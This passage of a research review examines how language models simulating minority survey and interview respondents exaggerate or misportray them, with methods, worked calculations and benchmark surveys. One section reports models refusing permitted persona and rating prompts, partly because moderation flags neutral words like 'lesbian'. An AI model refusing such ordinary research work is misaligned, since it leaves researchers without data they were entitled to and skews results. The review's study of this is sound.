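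Even if a remedy for flattening worked completely on slogans, that would be little evidence that it works on interviews. Simulated answers from blind people could be as varied as real ones and still consist entirely of things no blind person would say. Any remedy for flattening therefore also needs a check for misportrayal.

### Whether newer models still sound like outsiders

All four models in the misportrayal test are obsolete, so its counts are not estimates for 2026 models. Wang and colleagues argue that the faults will persist as long as models learn by predicting web text, but they make no claim about other kinds of training. Current models get much more training after that stage, so the argument covers less of what shapes their answers.

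Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of members, outsiders and model on models from 2025 or 2026. Lutz and colleagues come closest for non-binary people, with a study of five open models released in 2024 and 2025. Simulated non-binary people's self-descriptions varied less than those of any other gender and contained the most words that set them apart from the rest, while those of simulated men were among the most varied. This shows that the models still treat these groups unequally, but the study had no human self-descriptions with which to check whether the models sound like outsiders.

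There is some contrary evidence on judgment tasks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) had people predict how men and women would judge something. Their predictions about the other gender were much less accurate, especially when women predicted men's judgments, while the error of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, stayed comparatively stable for both genders. Wang and colleagues likewise found no misportrayal on judgment questions. A model may be able to predict a group's ratings well and still describe the group's life the way an outsider would.

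*Who are you?* (2026) applies a similar design to individuals, with a machine and a person's friends competing to imitate that person. Friends are a demanding comparison because they know the person much better than a stranger who shares no identity with them. The equivalent for a group would be a third human sample made up of members' partners, parents or colleagues. If a model portrays the group less accurately than these well-informed outsiders do, its errors are worse than being an outsider would explain.

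### Answers about the identity instead of the topic

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) devised the caricature test in *CoMPosT* to detect answers that focus on the persona at the expense of the topic, without needing human answers. They had GPT-4 write online forum comments as 15 personas, including a plain "person", on 30 subjects, each with a general and a specific version. They also had it answer 30 survey questions in an interview format.

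The test compares text generated from three kinds of prompt. The first includes both a persona and a topic, such as a non-binary person commenting on how to read guitar music. The second includes the topic but describes the writer only as "a person." The third includes the persona but no topic.

First, a simple program classifies each comment on guitar music as the non-binary person's or the plain person's, using the comment's embedding. Cheng and colleagues call the program's accuracy individuation. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and answers with that score can't be caricatures because nothing distinguishes them from the plain person's. A high score doesn't prove caricature, since real groups may also answer differently.

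The next step measures whether the difference comes from the identity crowding out the topic. The researchers find the words that separate the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts, and use the embeddings of those words to draw a line from topic to persona. If s is the average cosine similarity of a set of texts with that line, then

exaggeration = (s for both − s for topic only) ÷ (s for persona only − s for topic only).

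A score near 0 means the answers read like anyone's answers on the topic, while a score near 1 means they read like what the model writes about the identity when given no topic.

On the forum, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. The simulated non-binary guitarist described learning to read music as an empowering journey beyond the limits of gender, while the simulated man praised the guide's clear, step-by-step explanations. In interviews, non-binary and 80-year-old personas scored among the highest.

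General, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships produced the most caricature, and specific topics produced much less. Cheng and colleagues tested this with prompts ranging from the single word "health" to a detailed question about social media and mental health, and exaggeration fell as the wording became more specific. Scores for the survey questions were about as low as those for specific forum topics. A researcher who asks "What was the last thing that annoyed you at the clinic?" should get less caricature than one who asks for thoughts on health care.

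These results also come from an old version of GPT-4. *Shachi* (2025) reran the test, but on the even older GPT-3.5 Turbo. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) examines what happens when caricatured personas talk to each other in a simulated social network. It traces polarization in the network to how researchers built the personas, so a caricature can distort a group discussion as well as a single answer.

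A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When the prompt had no topic, the simulated woman wrote that she was pleased with her new vacuum cleaner. Simulated women still had some of the lowest scores, because the test checks whether answers stray from the topic, and a sexist remark can be on topic.

### The two answers about health care in both tests

Suppose a researcher asks 100 lesbians in Ohio about their health care, and asks 100 straight women to answer as if they were lesbians.

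| | Answer A, the affirming clinic | Answer B, the five-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance to members | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Average cosine distance to outsiders | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Similarity with the line from topic to persona | 0.34 | −0.22 |

In the misportrayal test, A is closer to the outsiders and B is closer to the members.

The caricature test also requires the model's answers as a plain "person", which average −0.30 on the line, and its texts written as a lesbian with no topic given, which average 0.50. The exaggeration score for A is (0.34 + 0.30) ÷ (0.50 + 0.30) = 0.8. For B it is (−0.22 + 0.30) ÷ 0.80 = 0.1. Measuring individuation requires many answers, so the researcher would generate 100 from each model. A program could easily pick out 100 answers like A, but it would do only a little better than chance on 100 like B, where the main clue is an occasional "my wife".

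The tests agree here, but they can disagree. If lesbians in that part of Ohio do talk mostly about finding an affirming clinic, A is closer to the members but still scores 0.8 for exaggeration. Researchers should then go by the human evidence. Conversely, a model might write about sports injuries for every lesbian who visits a clinic. Exaggeration would stay low because the answers are on topic, and only a comparison with real answers would reveal the mistake.

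### Words that set a group apart

Neither test identifies the stereotype. To do that, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, looked for words that a model uses more for one group than for a reference group. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write 2,700 self-descriptions in the voices of people of different races and genders, and used White people and men as the reference groups. A word counted as distinctive of Black women only if it set them apart from both White people and men.

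The calculation compares the odds of a word in two sets of text. Suppose "community" appears 40 times in 10,000 words by simulated lesbians and 10 times in 10,000 words by simulated straight women. The odds are about four times as high, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The standard error is roughly √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35, which gives a z-score of about 3.9, well above the usual cutoff of 1.96. The published method also adjusts for how common each word is overall. Researchers who check 2,000 words should use a stricter cutoff, since about 50 would exceed 1.96 by chance.

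The words that stood out were nearly all flattering, and a filter for insults would not catch any of them. They included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "identity" and "norms" for non-binary people. Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their newer models, where the words for White men included "beer", "computer" and "honesty".

*Marked Personas* compared models' descriptions of Black and White people with self-descriptions from an earlier study, using a published list of stereotypical traits. The models used more of the listed words than people did. But people used a wider range of them, including negative ones, while the models kept to favorable ones such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5 used more of the words listed for Black people in its White personas than in its Black ones, which shows that a fixed list can reveal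 little about how a group is portrayed.

A study of simulated respondents should also count the same words in real people's answers. If real lesbians also write "community" four times as often as straight women do, the model has reproduced a real difference.

### The case against embedding distance

Most of this evidence depends on embeddings, and there are good reasons to doubt that they can measure whether an answer sounds authentic. They can miss differences that any reader would notice. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differed only in the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. "I feel safe at my doctor's" and "I don't feel safe at my doctor's" might therefore have very similar embeddings.

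*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) shows that embedding similarity also depends partly on how long the texts are, regardless of their meaning. Wang and colleagues told the models in their study to write four or five sentences for most questions. If people's answers varied more in length, that could explain some of the models' apparent lack of variety.

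*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) studied conversations with an AI and found that embedding scores for how far each person's position had moved did not track the change people reported. Scores from a GPT model that read the text tracked it modestly.

The misportrayal test has a further weakness that comes from the geometry. If every list has length 1, the average cosine distance from a model's answer to a group's answers is

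½ × (squared distance to the group's center + the group's own variance).

Suppose a model's answer is equally far from both centers, with a squared distance of 0.4, but the variance is 0.6 among members and 0.4 among outsiders. The average distances are then 0.5 and 0.4, so the answer looks more like an outsider's only because the outsiders' answers are more alike. This could well happen in practice, because people imitating a group they don't belong to tend to fall back on the same few ideas.

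Wang and colleagues did not rely on embeddings alone. Four of their six measures used word overlap or the five-point scale, so a result such as 23 of 24 can't come from embeddings only. That answers the objection about negation fairly well, but not the one about variance, which affects average word overlap in a similar way. The most convincing reply would be a control that takes almost no extra work, in which some of the members' own answers are set aside and tested as if a model had written them. If these answers also come out closer to those of outsiders, the measure is at fault.

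Researchers can also easily control for length by comparing answers of similar length, or by using random groups of texts with the same lengths to measure how much similarity length alone produces. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* also recommends repeating the analysis with several embedding programs.

The other option is to have people read the answers, but the choice of readers matters. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), readers found AI-written personas more stereotypical than human-written ones, but also clearer and more informative. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang cite psychological research showing that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with, so a general panel might prefer answer A. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) studied how models describe communities that span a national border. It assigned each community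 an annotator, who scored 16 of the responses about it. A response with accurate facts could still score low if it presented life in one country as typical of the whole community. The study used these scores to check an AI judge that rated all the responses. A similar check on the answers about health care would have lesbians in Ohio read a mix of real and simulated answers, without knowing which are which, and mark those that sound like an outsider's idea of them.

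## Testing simulations of sexual and gender minorities

Several research teams have measured what language models write about gay, lesbian, bisexual and non-binary people. Most asked models for descriptions, stories or society's opinion, which doesn't show how a simulated member of the group would answer a survey. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) had models speak as queer people about ordinary subjects such as work and holidays. They compared the results with what the same models wrote as non-queer people, but had no answers from real people in either group.

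### What models know about society's views

Psychologists often measure stereotypes with the Stereotype Content Model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002. It rates a group's public image on warmth (how friendly, sincere and well-intentioned people think its members are) and competence (how capable, confident and independent they seem). A group can score high on one and low on the other, so a stereotype doesn't have to be wholly negative. Later research linked low scores on both to contempt, harassment and neglect.

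*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) used these scores to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 2 7B in August 2024. The questions, adapted from *STEREOMAP* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023), covered seven groups: women, men, non-binary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals. Ostrow and Lopez also put similar questions to 97 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The survey did not record respondents' sexuality, and nearly four in five were 35 or younger.

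People and models had to report how society sees each group rather than their own opinions. They rated how well words such as "sincere" or "capable" fit each group's image, chose the best word from a list, and supplied words of their own.

For the ratings, Ostrow and Lopez ranked the seven groups on each dimension and compared each model's ranking with the human one, using Spearman's correlation:

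ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a group's two ranks and n is the number of groups. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Ostrow and Lopez describe the correlations as strong for competence and moderate for warmth. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 reproduced the human pattern closely, with women highest on warmth, men highest on competence, and gay men, lesbians and bisexuals together in the middle. Their scores were higher overall. Gemini tended to rate a group high on one dimension and low on the other.

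A correlation across seven groups is weak evidence about the four minorities among them. If society ranks women first on warmth and men last, a model that got only those two right and ranked the other five groups at random would still average a correlation of 0.64. With seven groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

People and models supplied the most negative words for bisexual and non-binary people, including "confused", "lost" and "indecisive". "Confused" was among the five most common human answers for both groups, and among Gemini's five most common for bisexuals. Words for heterosexuals included "normal" and "natural". Words for the minorities also included "brave" and "resilient", which the scoring counts as competence but which allude to a history of discrimination.

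A model that lists "confused" here may be answering correctly, because many people do see bisexuals that way. The study shows that three models widely used in 2024, all now obsolete, had learned the stereotypes, but not that a simulated bisexual respondent would sound confused.

### Stories and descriptions

Ostrow and Lopez then had the models write 50 short texts about members of each group. Some prompts asked for a story or a character, and others for a description of an imagined person. The groups' relative competence scores roughly followed the survey, but the match was looser overall. A model's account of society's views therefore only partly predicted what it wrote when the prompt didn't mention society.

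Ostrow and Lopez identified the words most typical of each group by comparing how likely a word was in texts about that group and in general. The typical words for non-binary people, bisexuals and lesbians often concerned struggle. One non-binary character felt misunderstood by everyone around them, and a village condemned a bisexual character as a threat to its morals. "Love" was the most frequent word that GPT-3.5 and Gemini produced for gay men, lesbians and bisexuals.

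Stories are a poor guide to survey answers because they need trouble to drive the plot. "Dragon" was among GPT-3.5's most typical words for men, but a simulated man would be unlikely to mention dragons in a survey about commuting. One of the five prompts told the model to imagine being a member of the group and describe itself, but the study doesn't report those answers separately.

A study of many kinds of identity by Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found a similar gap between tasks. Every model tested wrote stories containing associations that it classified as harmful when asked to judge them. A developer who checks only whether a model recognizes stereotypes would miss the ones it writes.

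### Everyday questions answered in character

Ghosal and colleagues tested six open models (three versions of Llama 3, two of Qwen 2.5 and one of Gemma 3). They wrote prompts for five settings: renting a home, seeing a doctor, talking at work, writing a letter of recommendation, and general conversation. In some prompts the model played a person with a given identity, and in others it spoke to one.

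In one example, the smallest Llama model was told to take on the persona of a man and asked where he worked. It answered that he was an engineer who had spent ten years at a heavy machinery plant in a small Midwestern town. When the persona was a queer man, the model answered that he was a librarian at a community center and added, without being asked, that the center was inclusive and welcoming, which mattered to him as a queer person.

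To see how common this was, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer four yes-or-no questions about each text. They subtracted the share of "yes" answers for non-queer people from the share for queer people. For general conversation, the table shows the range of these differences across the largest model of each type.

| The text... | Difference when the model played the person | Difference when the model spoke to the person |
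|---|---|---|
| refers to or implies the person's gender or sexuality | 40 to 58 points | 1 to 18 points |
| implies a unique perspective because of identity | 39 to 67 points | −1 to 20 points |
| focuses more on gender or sexuality than on the setting | 33 to 43 points | −10 to 28 points |
| implies that the person belongs to a marginalized group | 43 to 70 points | 1 to 25 points |

Only the left-hand column applies to simulated respondents, and every difference in it is large. Models were much less likely to steer the conversation toward identity when speaking to a queer person than when playing one. A test of how politely a chatbot treats queer users could therefore miss the problem.

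The medical setting resembles a real use, because health researchers might want to simulate patients. When the models played the patient, texts for queer people referred to gender or sexuality 42 to 81 points more often. Ghosal and colleagues compare this with "trans broken arm syndrome", in which a doctor asks a transgender patient about hormones during a visit for something else. Gemma's queer patients often talked about pronouns, transition and hormone therapy, while its other patients talked more about symptoms and appointments.

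The researchers also looked for differences in subject matter that their four questions might have missed. They had the judging model list the topics in each text, 50 times over, and worked out how often each topic came up in each group. If P and Q are the two groups' topic distributions and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ × Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M).

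The measure of topic difference is 0 when both groups talk about the same things equally often and 1 when they have no topic in common. To test whether a difference was due to chance, Ghosal and colleagues shuffled the group labels at random and recalculated it. The difference was significant at the 1 percent level in most settings. For Llama 3.3, "family" was the leading topic in both groups, and both groups' topic lists included holidays and jobs. The list for queer people also included acceptance, coming out, community and pronouns, while the other list included Christmas, siblings and parenting.

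### How much of the difference is real

These numbers could overstate the effect of a queer persona. The question about implying someone's sexuality is hard to judge evenly, because a man who mentions his wife reveals his sexuality as much as a man who mentions his husband. Readers tend to overlook the first, and a small model may too. If 50 percent of simulated people in each group mentioned a partner and the judge counted only same-sex partners, the difference would be 50 points even though both groups mentioned partners equally often. The question of whether identity gets more attention than the setting is less open to this error, so its difference of 33 to 43 points is more convincing.

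The comparison group is another difficulty because it mixed people with no stated sexuality, such as "a man", with people given a majority label, such as "a cis man". The persona "queer man" differs from "man" both in naming a minority and in mentioning identity at all.

In a project called QueerGen, Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink had 14 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, complete sentences such as "The ___ should work as a". The subject had no identity label ("neighbour"), a majority label ("straight") or a minority label ("gay" or "bigender"). A program then scored how positive the completed sentences were. Sentences about unlabelled subjects generally scored highest, followed by those with majority labels and then those with minority labels. Gemini was an exception, with its lowest scores for unlabelled subjects.

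In QueerGen, adding "straight" also tended to change the results, so part of the effect of "gay" may come from labeling the person's sexuality at all. QueerGen used sentence completion, not role-play, but a researcher could easily adapt its design by running each simulated respondent with no stated sexuality, as straight, and as gay. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of those with no stated sexuality brought up sexuality, compared with 25 percent of the straight respondents and 55 percent of the gay ones, then 20 points of the 50-point difference would come from mentioning sexuality in the persona and 30 from the minority identity.

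The personas in *Unequal Voices* also contained little besides the identity. A silicon sample usually gives the model an age, a region, an education level and perhaps a political party, so the model has less to infer from the identity alone. The same models might bring up sexuality less often with fuller personas, though the study didn't test that.

The most important unknown is how often real people would mention their identity. Queer people may well do so more than straight people, even when asked about work. Ghosal and colleagues accept that some experiences are more common in marginalized groups, such as workplace discrimination against queer people in India, but reply that queer people also have routine conversations and that models shouldn't confine them to a few themes. This is a good argument against simulating queer people who talk about nothing else, but it doesn't establish how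 much talk of identity would be accurate. A researcher could ask 100 queer and 100 straight people where they work, and have the same judge read their replies.

### Which stereotypes members call harmful

Researchers with limited time have to choose which errors to look for, and one way to choose is to ask the people affected. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ adults about stereotypes that had harmed them personally, with separate questions on gender identity, sexual or romantic orientation, and the two combined. Harm could mean anything from emotional discomfort to violence or a lost job.

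Felkner and colleagues surveyed LGBTQ people about the stereotypes they face and sorted the answers by hand into 182 statements. These included claims that queer people are sinful or prey on children, that transgender people are faking their identity, and that lesbians are a category of pornography. From the statements they built 45,540 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence makes the claim about an LGBTQ identity and the other makes it about a straight or cisgender one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the first sentence the higher probability, so an unbiased model scores 50. The models they tested, such as BERT and GPT-2, generally showed considerable bias, but they are far too old for the results to be evidence about models in 2026.

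The 295 people were volunteers from mailing lists, chat groups and social media, but the list is still a useful guide to what members find damaging. A search for hostile stereotypes would also miss a lot. Nothing on the list resembles a cheerful librarian who praises the inclusiveness of the community center, so a simulated sample could avoid all 182 statements and still portray queer people as interested mainly in being queer.

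Harm and inaccuracy are also separate questions. One theme in the survey was that gay people have family problems. Some real gay men would say that their parents stopped speaking to them, so deleting such answers from a simulated sample because they seem like harmful stereotypes would make the sample less accurate. The researcher has to compare how often simulated and real gay men describe a break with their parents.

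Felkner and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training the models further on either news articles about LGBTQ issues or social media posts, with about 4.1 million sentences in each collection. The posts, which the researchers describe as written by community members, reduced it more. This fits the idea that models pick up stereotypes partly from what outsiders write, but the posts also differ from the news articles in many ways other than who wrote them.

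### The missing comparison with real respondents

None of these studies compared simulated gay, lesbian, bisexual, asexual or polyamorous respondents with real ones. The broader tests of simulated surveys, by Ratto and by Lee and colleagues, did not group people by sexuality. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' finding that models from 2023 described non-binary life more as outsiders do than as non-binary people do. That finding may not apply to current models or to groups defined by sexuality.

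There is therefore no measurement of how far a current model exaggerates or understates the opinions of bisexual people, for example. The stereotyping index would provide one, but it needs real answers as well as simulated ones, and real answers are harder to get from sexual minorities than from most groups.

### Deciding who belongs to the group

Researchers who study bias in language models define sexual and gender minorities differently. Ghosal and colleagues combined lesbian, gay and transgender people into one category. Ostrow and Lopez treated gay men, lesbians and bisexuals as separate groups and left out pansexual and queer people, partly to keep their survey short. *WinoQueer* uses nine overlapping categories and applies "gay" only to men. Felkner and colleagues cite a survey of 176 papers on gender bias, which found that most of the papers do not define gender.

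Combining groups can hide large errors, because an overestimate for lesbians and an underestimate for bisexual women may cancel out.

Survey researchers usually distinguish three things that "sexuality" can mean:

- identity, the word people use for themselves
- attraction, the sex or gender of the people they are drawn to
- behavior, the sex or gender of their partners

Sexual attraction, behavior and identity often don't coincide. A woman may be attracted to women, have been married to a man for 20 years and call herself straight. She belongs in a sample of sexual minorities defined by attraction, but not in one defined by identity or recent behavior. A persona that begins "You are a bisexual woman" states an identity, so its responses should be compared with those of women who call themselves bisexual. If the purpose is to plan a sexual health campaign, behavior matters more, so the persona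 should describe behavior and the human sample should be selected by it.

Many surveys that ask about sexual orientation offer only gay or lesbian, straight, bisexual and "something else" as answers, so asexual people end up in the last category with several other groups. Polyamory is a way of having relationships that people of any sexuality may practice, so identifying polyamorous people requires a separate question, which few general surveys ask.

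Some people also don't disclose their sexuality in surveys, and their opinions may differ from those of people who do. Suppose 100 people in a sample privately consider themselves bisexual. Sixty say so, and 70 percent of them support a policy. The other 40 tick "straight", and 40 percent of them support it. Support among all 100 is 58 percent (42 people plus 16), but the survey shows 70 percent among bisexual respondents.

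A model may well give 70 percent too, because the people who write about being bisexual are mostly those who are open about it. The simulation would then match the benchmark exactly but be 12 points off for bisexual people as a whole. The problem should be smaller with a private online questionnaire than with a phone interview, but it won't disappear. Researchers should describe such a result as a test on people who disclose their sexuality in surveys.

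### How many people the benchmark needs

If 5 percent of the 2,000 people in a survey are bisexual, their 100 answers have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 384 bisexual people:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384.

The number of people needed grows with the square of the precision, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many. The table shows how large a random sample of the general public would have to be.

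| Margin of error | Group members needed | Total sample if the group is 5% | Total sample if the group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | about 1,900 | about 9,600 |
| 5 points | 384 | about 7,700 | about 38,400 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | about 21,300 | about 106,700 |

These are minimums for one percentage in one group. An even split of 384 bisexual people into women and men leaves 192 of each, with a margin of error of about 7 points for each group and about 10 points for the difference between them. Weighting, which adjusts a sample to match the population, usually widens these margins. Unless a model greatly exaggerates the difference between bisexual women and bisexual men, a researcher will need a very large survey to detect the exaggeration.

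### Real surveys that could serve

Several existing surveys ask about sexuality and could provide a first test:

- The General Social Survey asks Americans about sexual identity and the sex of their partners, along with many social attitudes. Each round reaches only a few thousand people, so researchers would have to combine several.
- The National Health Interview Survey, also American, questions tens of thousands of adults a year. It suits questions about health and access to care, such as whether a lesbian in Ohio can see a doctor.
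- The National Survey of Family Growth covers identity, attraction and behavior, but only for Americans of childbearing age and mainly on family life and sexual health.
- The Cooperative Election Study has about 60,000 respondents in a national election year and asks about policy. It draws on opt-in panels, so false claims of a minority identity are a concern.
- The Generations study recruited about 1,500 lesbian, gay and bisexual Americans of three age groups through random sampling. It began in 2016, so its answers on politics are dated.
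- Britain's National Survey of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles also separates identity, attraction and experience.

Combining rounds of a survey works best for questions on which opinion changes slowly. Where opinion changes quickly, as on same-sex marriage, the combined figure would not describe any particular year, so it would be a poor benchmark for a model told that it is 2026. Researchers should also check that the questions about sexuality and gender stayed the same across rounds, because American federal agencies began removing gender identity questions from some surveys in 2025.

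The published results of these surveys may be in a model's training text, so a researcher may need new answers to test it. Using a random-sample panel whose members have already stated their sexuality costs less than surveying 8,000 members of the public. The researcher can invite every bisexual member and a similar number of straight ones to answer new questions.

The human questionnaire should ask about sexuality at the end, because respondents who have just answered several questions about it may still have it on their minds when they talk about their jobs. Simulated respondents get a similar reminder, since the prompt states their sexuality before the first question. Asking half of the human respondents at the start instead would show how much such a reminder matters. If those people talk about their identity only a little more than the others do, the reminder in the prompt would not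 justify a model's constant talk of it.

### When the model refuses to answer

Models sometimes decline to answer as a member of a minority, or reply with a general statement about not stereotyping people. Sosto and colleagues point out that moderation systems often flag words such as "queer" and "lesbian" even in neutral or positive sentences. Refusals may therefore be more common for the groups being studied.

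In Ostrow and Lopez's pilot tests, Gemini refused about a third of the prompts. GPT-3.5 refused none of the survey questions, while LLaMA 2 so often refused to choose a word from a list that the researchers left it out of that comparison. Refusal rates varied more by type of prompt than by group. In the writing task, the models refused most often when asked to describe an individual.

Refusals can also change the meaning of the remaining answers. People could choose negative words such as "cold" from Ostrow and Lopez's list, but models generally refused to use those words, so their list had only positive ones and their answers were bound to look more positive than people's. Gemini also refused many of the rating questions, so the researchers ran alternative wordings more often to collect enough answers, which may explain some of the difference between Gemini and the other models.

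Researchers should treat refusals as missing data and report how much they could change the results. Suppose 30 of 100 simulated lesbians refuse a question and 56 of the other 70 say yes. Excluding refusals, 80 percent say yes, but the figure could be anywhere from 56 percent, if all 30 would have said no, to 86 percent, if all 30 would have said yes. Among 100 simulated straight women, 4 refuse and 60 say yes, which gives 62.5 percent and a possible range of 60 to 64 percent. The yes rate appears 17.5 points higher among the simulated lesbians, but it could be anywhere from 26 points higher to 8 points lower.

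A person who refuses to answer has an opinion and keeps it private, which isn't true of a model, so the researcher can run the same persona again. Every group should get the same number of reruns. If the researcher has to change the wording, it should change for every group, because if lesbian and straight personas answer different prompts, a difference between them could come from the prompts. The researcher should also count evasive answers along with refusals. A reply that everyone's experience is unique contains no more information about a clinic's waiting list than a refusal does, but a program that looks only for apologies will record it as an answer.

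## Judging simulated interviews and focus groups

Researchers interview people when they don't yet know what to ask in a survey. Someone who agreed to talk about exercise may bring up retirement, and the researcher learns that retirement matters. Interviews also yield personal detail, such as what went wrong on a particular Saturday. The interviewer and the participant can also work out together what a question means, or whether it makes sense. One researcher interviewed by Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) for *'Simulacrum of Stories'* had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers little information about their own work, until some drivers replied that they got all the information they needed.

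A language model simulating an interview subject can bring up a theme the researcher had overlooked, if enough people have written about it. It can supply as much personal detail as the researcher wants, but nobody lived through the events it describes. It can also dispute a question, but it seldom does unless the prompt calls for it.

### Real and simulated heart patients

In *Framework-based qualitative analysis of free responses of Large Language Models*, Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) compared 16 people with heart failure to 32 patients simulated by a December 2022 version of GPT-3.5. The real patients, all aged 70 or over, told an interviewer in London between 2017 and 2019 what helped them to be physically active and what stopped them. Each had two simulated counterparts, one active and one inactive, matched on age, gender, other illnesses, heart attacks, implanted devices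 and whether they lived in a city.

The prompt described two actors who never step out of character, one playing a researcher and the other a patient. The model invented the first few questions, which filled in details of the patient's life. A researcher then asked the questions from the human study.

Three coders sorted quotes from the transcripts into 14 categories of influence on behavior, such as skills, goals and emotion. The categories came from the Theoretical Domains Framework, a standard list in health psychology. The coders then summarized similar quotes as belief statements. When all three separately coded two simulated transcripts, their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

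Six categories, including goals, social influences and beliefs about the consequences of exercise, mattered most to both real and simulated patients. But the interview questions came from the same framework as the categories and covered all 14, so anyone who answered them would have produced material for most of the categories. This makes the match weaker evidence that the simulation was realistic. Real and simulated patients differed in what they said within each category.

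| | Real patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| What discouraged them | Pain and breathlessness | Failing to meet their goals |
| What kept them active | Often habit or boredom | Plans, reminders and avoiding a heart attack |
| Retirement | Most raised it unprompted | Nobody raised it |
| Digressions | Common | None |
| Tone | 3 very friendly, 12 polite but neutral, 1 hesitant | Always friendly, confident and optimistic |

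When the interviewer asked a real 77-year-old woman whether her mood affected how much she exercised, she said she didn't know, because she had always done it. A simulated woman of the same age replied with a long paragraph about stress relief, manageable steps and perhaps seeing a therapist. The benefits of exercise took up 14 percent of the quotes from inactive simulated patients, compared with 4 percent for real inactive patients.

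Most of the simulated patients also recited the World Health Organization's exercise guidelines word for word. This is misportrayal, because they spoke as a clinician would, not as a patient. Amirova and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have written most of the model's training text about heart failure, or that its developers may have trained it to avoid giving bad medical advice. The interviews also showed a gender stereotype, with simulated women often mentioning their husbands while no simulated man mentioned a wife or partner.

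Chance is very unlikely to explain why retirement never came up. If a share p of a group would mention a theme, the probability that none of n people do is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5 and n = 32, that is about one in four billion.

Amirova and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 was not faithful enough to stand in for patients. When they repeated some of the interviews with GPT-4, the responses contained the same reasons for and against exercise, along with stage directions such as "nods thoughtfully". Both models are long obsolete, so the study's method is now more useful than its conclusion.

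### Interviews with newer models

By 2026, simulated interviews could be very hard to recognize. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of how AI agents identify the people behind anonymized text, had readers judge whether each of 100 interviews was real or simulated. Half were real, and readers were right 49.3 percent of the time, no better than chance. They labeled 69 percent of the real interviews and 70 percent of the simulated ones as real, so a transcript can seem real even if it isn't true of anyone.

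Simulated participants still tend to be cooperative, as they were in 2022. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, had 21 researchers try out their interview questions on participants simulated by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers often found the answers plausible but unsurprising, and nine worried that the interviews were too easy or unrealistically smooth. One researcher, who works with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, said the simulated participants' language was too advanced for her to practice rephrasing questions. When a persona called for hesitancy, the model began every answer with "um".

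A model may learn less about a person than it seems to, even from a real interview. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model given a person's interview predicted their value-laden decisions no better than baselines that had no information about the person. According to the study, the model's default assumptions would misrepresent people who depart from majority patterns. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews did improve predictions, but mostly of answers to a survey on subjects the interviews had covered.

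Unlike the heart-failure study, these studies did not use matched transcripts from real and simulated people. For stigmatized groups, more direct evidence comes from researchers who had interviewed members themselves and could compare the simulations with those interviews.

### What experienced interviewers found missing

In 2024, Kapania and colleagues asked 19 qualitative researchers to bring a transcript from one of their own studies. Each researcher wrote a persona for GPT-4 Turbo, interviewed it for 30 to 45 minutes, and compared the results with the transcript.

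Many researchers were at first surprised by how familiar the answers sounded. One who had interviewed older adults recognized their complaint that care homes gave them no say over their routines. Another found that the answers fit her results well, which made her wonder about her own study. She had recruited through social media, so she may have missed the same people who are missing from a model's training text.

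The faults became clearer after several questions. The answers averaged 357 words but mentioned few particular people, places or events. One researcher called this detail without depth. Another recalled occupational therapists who said in their first interview that they tried not to separate people with dementia from other residents, but admitted by the fourth day that they often did. The model gave only by-the-book answers like the therapists' first one.

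Some answers were plainly stereotyped. One researcher simulated an 18-year-old Latina from a low-income family in Texas who had been admitted to an Ivy League university, and then an applicant with no stated background. The applicant with no stated background had started preparing early, with plenty of resources and a supportive family. The Latina student's answers portrayed her community mainly as unsupportive and mentioned none of its strengths. A simulated artist used the phrase "Being non-binary and Black" to explain her views, although real interviewees don't always link their experiences to their identity so directly. In a study of workplace software, a simulated worker's answers mixed workers' views with benefits that only managers believed in.

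The researchers also raised objections that go beyond accuracy:

- **Consent.** A gig worker in one study clearly knew more about a sensitive subject than he wanted to say. A model would have answered anyway, drawing on text by people who never agreed to become research subjects.
- **Authority.** The researcher decides who the simulated person is, can run the interview again until the answers suit, and rarely meets any resistance.
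- **Erasure.** Simulated members of a group may take the place of real ones when others make decisions about them. One researcher feared that legislators would hear a distorted version of trans people's views instead of hearing from trans people.

Better models could reduce the distortion, but the rest of the third objection would remain, because even a perfectly accurate simulation of trans people would leave them out of the discussion. The objection is strongest when researchers use simulation to replace interviews and much weaker when they use it only to prepare for them.

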